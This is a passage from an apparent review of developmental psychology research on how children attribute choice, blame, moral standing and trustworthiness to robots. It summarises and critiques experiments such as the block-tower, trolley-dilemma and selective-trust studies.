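Children's views about people also change at the ages when psychologists test them on robots. Flanagan and Kushnir (2022) report in *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* that four-year-olds tend to think a person cannot choose to break a moral rule or resist a tempting food, while older children see both as choices. In a 2015 study by Kushnir and colleagues, when children said that someone was free, 84 per cent of their explanations named something else the person could have done. So if a five-year-old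 says a robot had no choice, we need to know whether the child would say the same of a person.

### The science game and the history game

Flanagan, Rottman and Howard made that comparison in *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?* (2019). They showed videos to 32 children aged five to seven in the north-eastern United States. Some children watched a boy called Billy, and the others watched a 35-centimetre toy robot called Robovie, the same name as the much larger machine in the closet study. A narrator explained that scientists had programmed the robot to play science games, or that Billy knew a lot about science because his parents were scientists. The children also heard several times that the robot, or Billy, only ever played the science game.

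They then saw a science game and a history game in the room and predicted which one the robot or boy would play. After each prediction, they said whether the robot or boy "chose to" or "had to" play that game.

In the first scenario, nothing prevented the robot or the boy from doing something else. Nearly all the children predicted that both would play the science game, which suggests that they had understood the introduction. The children disagreed about whether this was a choice, to about the same extent for the robot as for the boy. The result for the boy surprised Flanagan, Rottman and Howard, who suggested that some children may regard a strong liking as a constraint.

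In the moral scenario, playing the science game would hurt another child's feelings. The children expected Billy to switch to the history game, but only about half expected the robot to switch. They were again divided over whether the robot or Billy had a choice.

In the third scenario, which the researchers called a rational constraint, the science game was broken. The children expected both the robot and the boy to switch, and most said both had to.

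The broken game helps to explain the children's doubts in the moral scenario. If they had thought the program forced the robot to play the science game whatever happened, they should have expected it to keep trying when the game was broken. Instead, they seem to have doubted that another child's feelings would change what it did. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought the robot did not care about the other child, or that it could not recognise a moral reason at all. If either is right, a five-year-old might expect the daycare robot to stop when the window is jammed but not when there are cars below.

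In *Constrained Choice* (2021), the same researchers later compared children of these ages with adults. The table shows the children's predictions from the first experiment beside what the adults expected of the robot, as Flanagan and Kushnir summarise it.

| Scenario | Children on the boy | Children on the robot | Adults on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | Science game | Science game | Science game |
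| Science game upsets a playmate | History game | Evenly divided | Did not expect a switch |
| Science game is broken | History game | History game | Did not expect a switch |

The adults were more doubtful than the children that the robot could act flexibly, even when the game was broken. When nobody's feelings were at stake, the children in *Constrained Choice* thought the robot and the human child had similar amounts of free choice, while the adults thought the human had more. When the choice involved morality, both age groups thought the robot's actions were more constrained.

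The answers about choice are harder to interpret than the predictions, because "had to" has two meanings. A child who says that Billy had to play the history game may mean that nothing else was possible, or that kindness required it. Earlier work cited by Flanagan, Rottman and Howard found that children under seven are less likely than older children to say that people have a choice about moral actions. So a five-year-old who says that a robot "had to" refuse a harmful order may mean that refusing was right, rather than that the robot was unable to obey. The experimenter also asked the children to explain their answers, which might have shown which meaning they intended, but the 2019 paper does not report their explanations.

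The first experiment was also very small. Only 16 children watched the robot, so at least 13 would have had to give the same answer to rule out guessing by the usual statistical standard. Flanagan, Rottman and Howard concluded that children can see a programmed action as chosen, and that compatibilism may therefore come naturally to people. Their evidence for this is weak, since children who didn't understand the question would also have split about evenly.

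### Accidents that a machine could have avoided

In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) asked about choice more directly. They interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 about the voice assistant Alexa, the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba and Nao, after showing them a short video of each at work. In one set of stories, the machine did something harmless that someone had programmed it to do. For example, someone had programmed Roomba to clean only the bedroom, and it was doing so. In the others, the machine hurt someone's toe or made someone cry while doing its usual job. The children said whether the machine had acted on purpose or by accident, and whether it had to do this or could have chosen otherwise. The table shows the percentage of children who gave each answer.

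| Machine and action | Could choose otherwise | Acted on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nao, harmless action | 54 | 69 |
| Alexa, harmless action | 58 | 68 |
| Roomba, harmless action | 57 | 72 |
| Nao hurts a toe | 82 | 7 |
| Roomba hurts a toe | 74 | 3 |
| Nao makes someone cry | 84 | 19 |
| Alexa makes someone cry | 79 | 24 |

Most children thought the harm was an accident and that the machine could have avoided it. People judge a careless person in much the same way, and often blame him, though less than someone who meant harm. This suggests that children could blame a robot without believing it wanted to hurt anyone, but Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir did not ask about blame.

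These answers about what the robot could have done are compatible with the results of the experiment with the two games, in which children doubted that the robot would spare a playmate's feelings. A child can think that a robot is able to avoid hurting people and still not count on it to do so.

The harmless stories stated that the program allowed only one action, while the harmful ones just described the machine doing its usual job. The children may have been responding to this difference, so the table does not show that they think machines are freer when someone gets hurt.

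Older children were less likely to say that the robot could have done otherwise. For the harmless actions, the odds of saying so fell by 37 per cent with each year of age. At that rate, if 75 per cent of six-year-olds said so, for example, about 54 per cent of eight-year-olds and 32 per cent of ten-year-olds would. For the harmful actions, the odds fell by 26 per cent a year for the hurt toe and 37 per cent for the crying. Children up to the age of nine reliably said that the robot could have avoided the harm, but those aged ten and eleven did not.

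One seven-year-old said of Roomba that people send it to clean rooms, "but basically it has to move no matter what". Children who thought that a machine could have avoided the harm tended to attribute more of a mind to it, including the ability to think and know good from bad. This link was modest, but it held for all three machines after the researchers accounted for age.

The meaning of "on purpose" may also change with age. Older children were more likely than younger ones to say that a machine had carried out its harmless program on purpose, even though they were less likely to think it had a choice. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir suggest that older children may have meant "by design", as in "the kettle switches itself off on purpose". In that sense, a robot can do something on purpose without deserving praise or blame.

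### A person at the controls

In these studies, people influenced the machine by programming it beforehand. Other researchers have put a person with a remote control in the room. In *Remote control and children's understanding of robots* (Somanader, Saylor and Levin, 2011), 66 children aged four and five watched a wheeled robot called Sparky, which had a head and eyes, roll up to a red ball and a green ball and hit each one. In one version, Sparky seemed to act by itself. In the other, the experimenter pressed a red or green button before each move and told the children that the button made Sparky hit the matching ball. In both versions, a second experimenter secretly steered the robot from the next room.

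The children then answered questions about Sparky, including whether it could see the child, think, count to five, and remember the child after he or she had left. Children who had seen no remote control said yes to 59 per cent of these four questions on average, compared with 40 per cent for those who had seen one. The remote therefore changed their view of Sparky's mental abilities, but it made no reliable difference to their view of what kind of object Sparky was, as judged by their answers about being alive, getting hungry, wires and metal.

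Some of the children may not have understood who was moving the robot. When the experimenter asked whether Sparky had moved by himself or something else had made him move, 28 of the 32 five-year-olds answered correctly for the version they had seen. Only 18 of the 34 four-year-olds did, about as many as would be expected from guessing. Somanader and colleagues adjusted their main analysis for this, but we should be more cautious about the result for four-year-olds.

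In a 2016 study, Chernyak and Gary compared a robot dog that moved on its own with one that a person controlled remotely. Flanagan and Kushnir report that children aged five and seven were more likely to say that the self-moving dog could get upset or hurt, and that nobody should harm it. The effect on moral concern may depend on age. In a 2013 study by Chernyak and Gary, in which the experimenter held a video game controller, only the seven-year-olds showed more concern for the self-moving dog.

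Neither study included questions about whether the robot was free to choose or who was responsible for what it did. A child who thinks a remote-controlled robot sees and remembers less might also blame it less, but testing this would require a robot that does something wrong.

### The block tower

In Gabriel Lopez-Mobilia's 2015 dissertation, *Children's psychological and moral attributions to a humanoid robot*, a Nao robot called Robbie knocks down another child's block tower. The first of the dissertation's two studies involved 34 five-year-olds and 33 seven-year-olds. For half of the children, a second experimenter held a controller connected to the robot by a green cable and said things like "I'm making Robbie stand up". For the others, there was no controller, and the same experimenter only remarked that Robbie was standing up.

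The children watched the robot, Robbie, stretch, walk and wave. They then went to another room and rated its abilities, including whether it could do things on purpose, on a four-point scale from 0 ("no, not at all") to 3 ("yes, a lot"). When they came back, they heard that a child had built the tower and was saving it to show friends. Robbie walked over and punched the tower down.

Back in the interview room, with the doors closed, the children used the same scale to judge whether the damage was Robbie's fault, whether Robbie was bad and whether Robbie should get in trouble. They answered the same questions about the second experimenter, then rated the robot's abilities again.

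Lopez-Mobilia had predicted that children would blame the robot more when it seemed to act on its own. Averaged over the three questions, the robot's blame score was 1.75 when it seemed autonomous and 1.60 when the experimenter held the controller, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experimenter's score was 0.35 when the robot seemed autonomous and 1.68 when the experimenter held the controller. The children understood that a person with a controller bears responsibility, but they did not blame the robot much less because of it. When the controller was in view, 27 of the 34 children gave at least some blame to both the robot and the experimenter.

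Boys seemed to blame the autonomous robot more than the controlled one, while girls seemed to blame it less. Lopez-Mobilia had not predicted this difference, and with so few children in each group, it may not recur.

Five- and seven-year-olds did not differ in how much they thought the damage was the robot's fault. But the seven-year-olds were more inclined to call the robot bad, and the five-year-olds were more inclined to say it had knocked down the tower by accident. The five-year-olds also attributed more of a mind to the robot, but did not judge it more harshly.

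Lopez-Mobilia then used mediation analysis to test whether signs of autonomy lead children to blame the robot more by making them think it can do things on purpose. Children who saw no controller rated the robot's ability to do things on purpose 0.62 points higher than the others did. Among children who saw the same version, each extra point on that rating went with about 0.21 more points of blame. Multiplying the two numbers gives an indirect effect of autonomy on blame of 0.13 points.

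Lopez-Mobilia tested whether chance could explain this figure by repeating the calculation on 1,000 random samples drawn from the children's data, with some children appearing more than once and others not at all. The middle 95 per cent of the results ran from 0.003 to 0.381, which just excludes zero, so the indirect effect counts as statistically significant.

This is a small effect on a scale from 0 to 3. The dissertation calls it a large mediation because it accounts for 87 per cent of autonomy's influence on blame, but that influence was only 0.15 points (1.75 versus 1.60).

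The timing of the questions is also a problem. The rating of whether the robot could do things on purpose averaged two answers, one given before the tower fell and one given after the questions about blame. Among children who saw the autonomous robot, the rating rose from 1.18 to 1.85 between the two. Some children may therefore have blamed the robot first and only then decided that it could act on purpose. When Lopez-Mobilia examined the two versions separately, the link between this rating and blame was reliable only among children who had seen the controller. The study suggests but does not establish that autonomy affects blame by changing whether children think the robot can act on purpose.

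The second study, with 44 new children aged five and seven, could not test the indirect effect again because the robot seemed autonomous to all of them. They watched it destroy the tower in a recorded video that the experimenter presented as a live feed from the next room. Lopez-Mobilia expected that seeing the robot do wrong would make children attribute more agency to it, such as planning and thinking, but not more feeling. The results did not support this. The only rating that rose was the five-year-olds' belief that the robot could do things on purpose, from 1.30 to 2.05. The seven-year-olds started at 2.09 on this rating and hardly changed.

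The study confirmed that children who thought the robot could do things on purpose blamed it more. Beliefs about its thinking, memory and plans did not predict overall blame in the same way. If this is right, how much children blame a robot depends more on whether they think it can act on purpose than on how clever it seems.

These experiments provide little evidence about obedience, since nobody ordered Robbie to knock down the tower. The version with the controller comes closest to testing it, because the robot did what a person made it do. Many children still blamed the robot, which suggests that they might also blame one for carrying out a harmful order. But a robot controlled through a cable cannot refuse, and children might judge a robot more harshly if it understands an order and carries it out.

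Lopez-Mobilia also did not ask about praise. The dissertation describes a 2014 finding by Heather Gary that adults gave a robot more credit for helping with a task when it seemed autonomous. This effect also depended on how much agency they attributed to the robot. No one has tested whether children would give the daycare robot more credit for refusing if it seemed to have decided alone.

### The robot, the operator and the programmer

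Adults also blame robots, though they are less willing than children to say that robots have a choice. In an older experiment by Kahn and colleagues, described by the University of Washington, 40 undergraduates took part in a scavenger hunt run by Robovie, a robot that a hidden researcher controlled. Each had two minutes to find items from a list and would win $20 for finding seven. All of them found at least seven, but Robovie insisted they had found only five. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent gave it at least some of the blame for the lost prize.

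The students judged a robot that had just cost them money, while the children judged one that had wronged a stranger, so we cannot use the two experiments to compare age groups. Lopez-Mobilia reports that participants in the scavenger hunt held the robot more accountable than a vending machine but less accountable than a person, a comparison the tower studies lacked. A vending machine can also keep someone's money, so participants were judging more than whether the robot had caused the loss.

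A child who says the broken tower is Robbie's fault might say the same of a football that knocked it down. The other two questions, about whether Robbie was bad and should get in trouble, make this less likely, since few people would punish a ball. A third version, in which a rolling ball or an ordinary machine destroys the tower, would show how much of the blame has to do with the robot's mind.

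Children may also blame the robot because they are really thinking of the people who made it. Their answers about the second experimenter are partial evidence against this explanation. When the controller was in view, children blamed the experimenter but still blamed the robot as well. Children who thought the robot was better able to think also blamed the experimenter less, as if a more capable robot could take on some of the responsibility.

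Even so, politeness may have led children to put more of the blame on the robot, since several seemed reluctant to say anything bad about an adult they had just met. Early in the study, the experimenter with the controller also sometimes announced, "I'm making Robbie knock over the tower", but later always kept silent at that moment. Lopez-Mobilia kept no record of which children heard the announcement, so nobody can check whether it led children to blame the robot less.

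Programming a robot is also different from holding its controller, but neither study asked how much blame the builder or programmer deserved. Lopez-Mobilia asked the children in the first study only whether someone had built Robbie, and those in the second how robots work and what usually controls them. When the experimenter asked a seven-year-old girl in the second study whether the damage was Robbie's fault, she suspected that somebody was "messing with the controls" and gave that person half of the blame, although she had seen no one near the robot. A boy of the same age thought that Robbie made its own choices when the programmer's instructions stopped. He explained that a computer controls Robbie and a person controls the computer, "But if he ever has free time it's controlled by him." Children might therefore have blamed the autonomous robot less if the experimenter had also asked them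 to judge its maker.

In the experiment with the two games, the children may have been judging the story rather than the robot. The narrator told them repeatedly that the robot only played the science game, and they may have treated this as a rule of the story. Billy's version partly controls for this, because the narrator repeated the same statement about him, and the children still expected him to behave differently when a playmate might be upset. But having scientists for parents is a much weaker constraint than being programmed. The robot's introduction therefore gave the children a better reason to think that it could not change, which may partly explain why they had more doubts about it.

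It is also unclear what children think a program is, and Flanagan and Kushnir knew of no research on the question. In *The minds of machines*, the interviewers explained the word "program" only to the 16 children who seemed confused or asked about it, telling them that someone had made the machine do something. Thirteen of the 16 said that the machines could choose to go against their programs, compared with about half of the other children, although the explanation might be expected to make a machine seem less free. The group is tiny, and these children may still have been confused. They may also have thought of a program as like an instruction from a parent, which a child is supposed to follow but can ignore.

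## Experiments on rule-breaking robots and on whether robots deserve protection

A child can blame a robot for knocking down a block tower and still grant it moral standing, for example by thinking nobody should hit it in return. Zeng and colleagues studied how blame and moral standing are related by telling children how a robot had behaved and then asking whether to save it from an accident. Other psychologists have used robots that did nothing wrong and asked whether it is all right to push them, shout at them or give them less than their share.

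### Saving robots that behaved well or badly

Zeng and colleagues ran two studies with five- and six-year-olds in Changsha. In the first, 36 children heard stories about conventional rules, in which humans and robots waited in line or pushed in, offered a seat or did not, and cleared up their rubbish or left it. In the second, 38 different children heard stories about moral rules, in which bad characters drove dangerously, attacked people or threw objects at them, while good ones kept others safe. Good and bad characters wore different colours, and the researchers swapped the colours for some of the children.

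Each of the vehicle dilemmas that followed involved only humans or only robots, and diverting the vehicle would make it hit whoever was on the side road. In half of the dilemmas, one character stood on each road, and both had behaved equally well or equally badly. In the other half, five characters who had all behaved well or all behaved badly stood on one road, and one character who had behaved the opposite way stood on the other.

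The table shows how often children diverted the vehicle, and the average rating they gave on a row of faces from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

| In the vehicle's path | On the side road | Diverted: humans | Diverted: robots | Rating: humans | Rating: robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Study 1: conventional rules* | | | | | |
| Good | Good | 99% | 97% | 5.76 | 5.85 |
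| Good | Bad | 99% | 99% | 6.20 | 6.13 |
| Bad | Good | 3% | 1% | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Bad | Bad | 32% | 26% | 2.84 | 2.65 |
| *Study 2: moral rules* | | | | | |
| Good | Good | 98% | 97% | 5.80 | 5.92 |
| Good | Bad | 100% | 100% | 6.59 | 6.72 |
| Bad | Good | 1% | 1% | 1.39 | 1.26 |
| Bad | Bad | 27% | 18% | 2.78 | 2.28 |

Children nearly always rescued good characters and rarely rescued bad ones. Zeng and colleagues measured each effect with partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. It was 0.93 in the first study and 0.96 in the second for the past behaviour of whoever was in the vehicle's path, but only 0.16 and 0.20 for whether the characters were humans or robots. Children diverted the vehicle slightly more often for humans, but this difference disappeared when the researchers checked it with another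 statistical model. Because so many answers were close to 0 or 100 per cent, a difference between humans and robots would have been hard to detect.

One result suggests that the children did not weigh the two roads as an adult might. When a good character stood on each road, they almost always diverted the vehicle, even though this saved one character and killed the other. They took some notice of the side road, since they were more willing to save a bad character if the character on the other road was bad too. But many may simply have felt that a good character in danger needed help.

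The ratings provide the main evidence that children treat humans and robots differently. In the second study, children thought it as appropriate to save a good robot as a good human, but less appropriate to save a bad robot than a bad human (partial eta squared = 0.31 for the interaction). Averaged over the two kinds of side road, saving a bad human scored 2.09 and saving a bad robot 1.77. Both scores are low, so the children did not think a violent human deserved rescuing, and they thought a violent robot deserved it slightly less. In the first study, saving a bad human averaged 2.39 and saving a bad robot 2.23, but the difference was not reliable.

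It is also unclear what the children were rating. According to the article, they rated their own decisions. But in nearly every dilemma with a good character on the side road, they left bad characters to be hit, and the average ratings for those dilemmas were below 2. If they were rating their own decisions, they did something they thought was wrong. More likely, they were rating the idea of saving the bad character. They may also have pointed to an unhappy face because someone was about to get run over.

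These results seem to fit the researchers' prediction that only moral rules would set humans apart from robots, but Zeng and colleagues call the contrast between the two studies suggestive rather than conclusive. When they analysed both sets of ratings together, the difference between the studies had a p-value of 0.082, above the usual limit of 0.05. This means that if there were no real difference, one at least this large would still appear about eight times in a hundred. An effect that is reliable in one study and not in the other may still be the same size in both.

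The results also cannot show that children value a good robot's life as much as a good human's, because no child had to choose between a human and a robot. The researchers did not ask whether the robots could feel pain or be repaired. A child who thinks a broken robot can be repaired has less reason to worry about it, whether or not the child believes it has feelings.

### Breaking a rule without disobeying anyone

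The robots in these stories broke rules but did not disobey orders. A rule about queuing applies to everyone in the queue, while a particular person gives an order to a particular robot. A robot whose owner tells it to push in must either break the rule or disobey the order. In Changsha, nobody gave the robots orders, so the children could judge only how they had behaved.

The studies show that young children can hold a robot's past behaviour against it. Littering or jumping a queue was enough to make most of them leave a robot in the path of a vehicle. Children might care less about what happens to a robot that refuses if they see the refusal as bad behaviour, and more if they see it as good behaviour, as they might when the daycare robot keeps the ball away from the traffic.

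By the same reasoning, obedience might not protect a robot. One of the moral stories was about throwing objects at people, which resembles a robot throwing a ball into the street on a child's orders. Children might group this robot with the bad ones, or they might think that the order excuses it. Researchers could test this by adding a person to the story who tells the robot to throw the object.

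The method probably made past behaviour seem more important than it would in daily life. The experimenter had explained which behaviour was good and which was bad, and the colours were a constant reminder. In daily life, a child who has watched a robot refuse to tidy up has no such labels, and may also remember that the robot was fun to play with.

### Robots, boys and toy bears

Madeline Reinecke, Matti Wilks and Paul Bloom asked about a robot that was only a victim. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (2025), they report three studies with 415 children in total and one with 156 adults, all in North America.

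In the first study, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about a boy called Matt who pushed Drew to the ground and called Drew a mean name. Depending on the version a child heard, Drew was another boy, a robot or a toy bear. The children said whether this hurt Drew and whether Matt should get in trouble. They also answered questions about agency, such as whether Drew could plan and remember, and about experience, such as whether Drew could feel fear and hunger. Whenever they said yes, the experimenter asked how much, which gave a score from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot). Adults answered the same questions online.

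| Average score (0–3) | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Children: experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Children: Matt's act hurt Drew | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Adults: agency | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Adults: experience | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Adults: Matt's act hurt Drew | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The children judged the robot roughly as able to think as the boy but less able to feel. Even so, they wanted Matt punished almost as much for attacking the robot (2.43) as for attacking the boy (2.58), and much less for attacking the bear (1.56). The adults agreed that a robot can think to some extent, but they saw little difference between the robot and the bear in whether they could have feelings or be hurt.

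The second study with children examined how these views change with age. Each of 148 children aged five to ten judged the boy, the robot and the bear. Reinecke and colleagues asked whether Matt's behaviour was okay instead of asking about hurt, because a person can believe that something suffers without caring about it. Overall, the children thought mistreating the robot was nearly as bad as mistreating the boy. The difference was 0.31 points, compared with 1.14 points between the bear and the boy.

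Older children attributed less of a mind to the robot, and the decline was about one and a half times as steep for experience as for agency. They were also more accepting of attacks on the robot and wanted less punishment for them. Shen (2015) found a similar difference at later ages in *Children’s Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, in which children and teenagers saw a person hit a robot or a virtual character with a book. Most thought hitting the robot was morally wrong, and eight- and nine-year-olds thought so more often than teenagers.

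Children can say that a robot matters without giving anything up, so the last study tested whether they would share something valuable with one. A further 151 children aged five to ten received four tokens that they could exchange for a prize, and decided separately how many to give to a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock. Reinecke and colleagues had predicted that the boy would get more than the robot, but the difference was not significant. The only reliable differences were that the boy and the robot each got more than the rock. Older children gave the robot less relative to the boy than younger children did, though this trend only just reached statistical significance.

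Some children gave tokens to the rock, so donations do not reflect moral concern alone. Children may have wanted to look generous because the experimenter was watching, or they may have enjoyed handing out tokens or thought that every character should get a turn. The results for the robot are more convincing because the rock got fewer tokens, but they do not show that the children thought a robot could benefit from one.

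### Vacuum cleaners, boxes and stickers

Children seem to think that even machines that look nothing like people deserve some protection. In their interviews about Nao, Alexa and Roomba, Flanagan and colleagues also asked children whether it was okay to hit or yell at each machine. On a scale from 0 (okay) to 3 (not okay a lot), the average scores were nearly the same, at 1.92 for Nao, 1.95 for Alexa and 1.84 for Roomba. For all three machines, scores fell by 0.14 points with each year of age. At that rate, an 11-year-old would score about one point lower than a four-year-old.

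The younger children did not seem to mistake the machines for people. Children of all ages rated Nao as slightly more like a computer than a person, and Alexa and Roomba as even more like computers. A child can therefore see Nao as more like a computer than a person and still think that nobody should hit it.

Sommer and colleagues got a different result for age in 2019. *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* (Ayalon, Hok and colleagues, 2023) describes their study, in which children aged four to ten saw someone "harm" various things by placing a box over them. The children cared about robots less than about living things but more than about other objects. Older children were more accepting than younger ones when the box went over an object or an animal-like robot, but children's views on humanoid robots did not change with age.

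Ayalon and colleagues studied fairness with 139 children in the United States and 134 in Israel, all aged four to nine. In their story, two characters cleaned up well, but only one sticker was left as a prize. The experimenter could give it to one of them, a child, or throw it away, and gave it to the child. The other character, a second child or a robot, would have got nothing either way. This separates fairness from kindness, because throwing the sticker away would have made things equal without helping anyone.

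The American children saw only a picture of the robot. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (very fair), they rated the decision 2.05 on average when the robot missed out and 1.53 when the second child did. The Israeli children judged both cases and also watched an 11-second video of the robot moving jerkily. Four- and five-year-olds in Israel rated the two cases similarly (2.17 for the robot and 1.98 for the child), but eight- and nine-year-olds thought leaving out the robot was much fairer than leaving out the child (2.78 against 1.49).

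The age difference was even larger for anger. On a scale from 1 to 4, the youngest Israeli children expected the robot to be about as angry as the child (3.15 for the robot and 3.20 for the child), while the oldest expected it to be far less angry (1.78 and 3.59). However, the children were asked how mad the robot would be, which suggests that it would be at least somewhat mad. There was also no toy or other object for comparison, so the youngest might have expected anything that missed out on a sticker to be angry.

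| Study | Ages | What children judged | Change with age for robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 5–6 | Saving a robot from a vehicle | Not studied |
| Reinecke and colleagues | 5–10 | Pushing or insulting a robot | Less concern |
| Reinecke and colleagues | 5–10 | Giving a robot tokens | Slightly less generous |
| Flanagan and colleagues | 4–11 | Hitting or yelling at a machine | Less concern |
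| Sommer and colleagues | 4–10 | Putting a box over a robot | Less concern for animal-like robots, no change for humanoid ones |
| Ayalon and colleagues, United States | 4–9 | Leaving a robot without a sticker | No reliable change in fairness |
| Ayalon and colleagues, Israel | 4–9 | Leaving a robot without a sticker | Fairer to leave it out |

When studies compared robots with both people and ordinary objects, children usually placed robots in between. Most studies that compared ages found that older children are less concerned about robots, as did the closet study by Kahn and colleagues. The exceptions may be due to how the studies measured concern. Putting a box over a robot's head is a mild harm, and children of any age may find it slightly mean. The American children in the fairness study saw only a picture of the robot, and Ayalon and colleagues suspect that these children imagined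 one much like those in films. The two samples also differed in country and in whether children judged one case or both, so we cannot be sure that the video caused the difference in results.

All of these studies are cross-sectional, so the decline may partly reflect differences in the children's early experience with talking machines. Flanagan and colleagues asked parents what kinds of technology their children had used and found that this made no difference to the children's answers. But they did not ask how often the children used it or what for.

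### Whether young children just say yes

Part of the decline could come from yes bias, young children's tendency to say yes to a yes-or-no question whatever it is about. Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule it out in their questions about feelings and thoughts. A four-year-old who says yes to everything gets at least 1 out of 3 for each answer, because only a no scores 0. If children grow out of the bias, their average scores will fall even if their beliefs about robots stay the same.

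Comparing the robot with something that obviously has no feelings, such as the rock, is a better test for a yes bias than comparing it with a boy. A boy really can feel hungry and afraid, so older children continue to say yes about him while they begin to say no about the robot. The younger children in the token study gave the rock and the toy bear surprisingly high scores for mental life, as we would expect if they had a yes bias. Reinecke and colleagues wondered whether these children were pretending, which would also raise the scores.

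Even so, the feelings children attributed to the robot declined more steeply than those they attributed to the rock. A general habit of saying yes should affect both about equally, although the rock's scores may have had less room to fall. The children in the first study also gave the robot a much higher score for agency than they gave the bear, so they were not agreeing to everything.

The follow-up question about how much also matters. When Reinecke and colleagues counted only the yes and no answers in that first study, the children did not distinguish between the boy, the robot and the bear in whether Matt had hurt them or should get in trouble. The differences appeared only in how strongly the children agreed. A researcher who asked only yes-or-no questions might have concluded that children think a toy bear suffers as much as a boy.

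A yes bias cannot explain the results of questions that don't offer "yes" as an answer. Flanagan and colleagues asked if hitting a machine was "okay or not okay", and concern still fell with age. A child who always picks the last option would seem protective in that study, but Ayalon and colleagues varied whether "fair" or "unfair" came first, and older children in Israel still differed from younger ones. Giving away tokens does not require children to choose between words. The decline in moral concern is therefore probably real, while the decline in attributed feelings may be smaller than it appears.

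The Warsaw experiment also used yes-or-no questions, but its youngest children were seven, so a bias toward answering yes is less likely than with preschoolers. Such a bias also cannot easily explain why children who saw the refusal said yes more often than those who did not, since both groups answered the same questions.

### Whether concern for robots depends on their minds

Children may protect robots because they think robots can feel, and several results support this. In the study where children judged whether Matt's behaviour was okay, those who attributed more experience to a character were less accepting of attacks on it, and experience predicted their acceptance better than agency did. In the study with the tokens, children who attributed more of a mind to a character gave it more. In Chernyak and Gary's study, children attributed more feelings to a robot dog and showed more concern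 for it when it moved by itself.

But these results do not establish that children are concerned about a robot because they attribute a mind to it. Warm-heartedness may lead a child both to say generous things about a robot's feelings and to share tokens with it. A child who already thinks that hitting a robot is wrong may conclude that it must hurt. In the experiment with the dog, seeing it move by itself may have increased the children's concern without changing their beliefs about its mind, for example by making it seem more like a pet.

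Some evidence counts against the idea that children's concern for a robot depends entirely on the feelings they attribute to it. Flanagan and colleagues found that children attributed more than twice as much experience to Nao as to Roomba (0.83 against 0.35), yet thought it just as bad to hit either. In the American part of the fairness study, older children expected the robot to be less angry than younger children did, but they did not think it any fairer to leave the robot out. In the study with the boy, the robot and the bear, children's concern for the robot fell with age less than a third as fast as the experience they attributed to it.

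Children's explanations point to another source of concern. One ten-year-old told Flanagan and colleagues that yelling at a machine was not okay because "the microphone sensors might break if you yell too loudly". Another ten-year-old said that the robot would feel sad. Both answers would get the same score, although the first child was concerned about damage to property and the second about the robot's feelings.

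In *Empathy or Utility*, Oh, Zhang and Xu had 80 children aged four to eight make up stories with either a human or an AI partner. The children thought they should treat both kinds of partner well. They gave the human's needs and feelings as reasons, but for the AI they talked about keeping it working. They also denied that the AI had feelings or physical needs. The AI was not a robot, and children might talk more about feelings if it had a face.

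Children's concern about robots therefore probably comes partly from believing that robots have feelings and partly from ordinary respect for useful things. To separate the two, researchers could tell children that one robot can feel pain and that an otherwise identical one cannot, much as Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi did with other mental capacities to study trust. They could also vary whether the robot is expensive or worthless. If children are as protective of an expensive robot that feels nothing as they are of a worthless one that feels pain, researchers cannot learn what children think a robot is from a single question about hitting one.

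Why a child is concerned about a robot may affect how the child reacts when an adult corrects it for disobeying. If the teacher switches off the daycare robot after it refuses to throw the ball, a child who wants to keep the robot working has no reason to object, since switching it off does not damage it, but a child who believes the robot is afraid might object strongly. The plain refusal in Warsaw did not make the robot seem more emotional, so a refusal like that may do little to encourage this belief.

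## Experiments on learning from accurate and inaccurate robots

A child may want to protect a robot without believing what it says. For example, a five-year-old may be upset to see someone hit the daycare robot but still ask a teacher rather than the robot what is on the other side of a wall. To find out which robots children believe, psychologists use a procedure they first developed with human informants. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* reports that in the classic version, preschoolers usually believe a person who has named familiar objects correctly over one who has named them incorrectly.

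### One session, step by step

*What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes how Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman adapted the procedure for robots and three-year-olds. Each child watches a video of a woman sitting between two Nao robots, identical except that one is purple and the other orange. The woman asks them to name things the child knows, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One robot gets every name right and the other gets them all wrong. The accurate robot is purple for some children and orange for others, so a colour preference cannot explain the result.

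The child then sees a picture of something few people could name, such as a blob of plastic. A researcher asks which robot the child would like to ask about it. Both robots then answer, one with "gobi" and the other with "danu", and the researcher asks which name is right. The researchers made up both words, so the child cannot know the answer and has only the robots' past accuracy as a guide. Psychologists score the answers to the two questions separately, as asking and endorsing. A child might ask the purple robot out of curiosity and then decide that "danu" sounds better.

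Some children will pick the accurate robot by luck, so researchers compare the result with chance. If 17 children each answer one question, for example, 14 of them might choose the accurate robot. If they were all guessing, this would be like getting 14 heads in 17 coin tosses. Of the 131,072 possible sequences of tosses, 834 contain at least 14 heads, which is about 0.6 per cent. Researchers usually double this figure, to 1.3 per cent, to include equally lopsided results in favour of the inaccurate robot. Because 1.3 per cent is below the usual limit of 5 per cent, they would conclude that the children were not just guessing. If only 12 of the 17 had chosen the accurate robot, the doubled figure would be 14 per cent, and they could not rule out luck.

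Most researchers repeat the test with several objects, because they can learn little about a child from one choice. Even with four objects, a child who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of choosing the accurate robot every time. Researchers therefore average the scores of many children, which can hide differences between them. An average of 75 per cent could mean that every child somewhat favoured the accurate robot, or that half always chose it and half were guessing.

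A child who prefers the accurate robot may have learned to trust it, or may only have learned to avoid the inaccurate one. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to test children with one robot at a time or vary how accurate each robot is.

### Choosing between two machines

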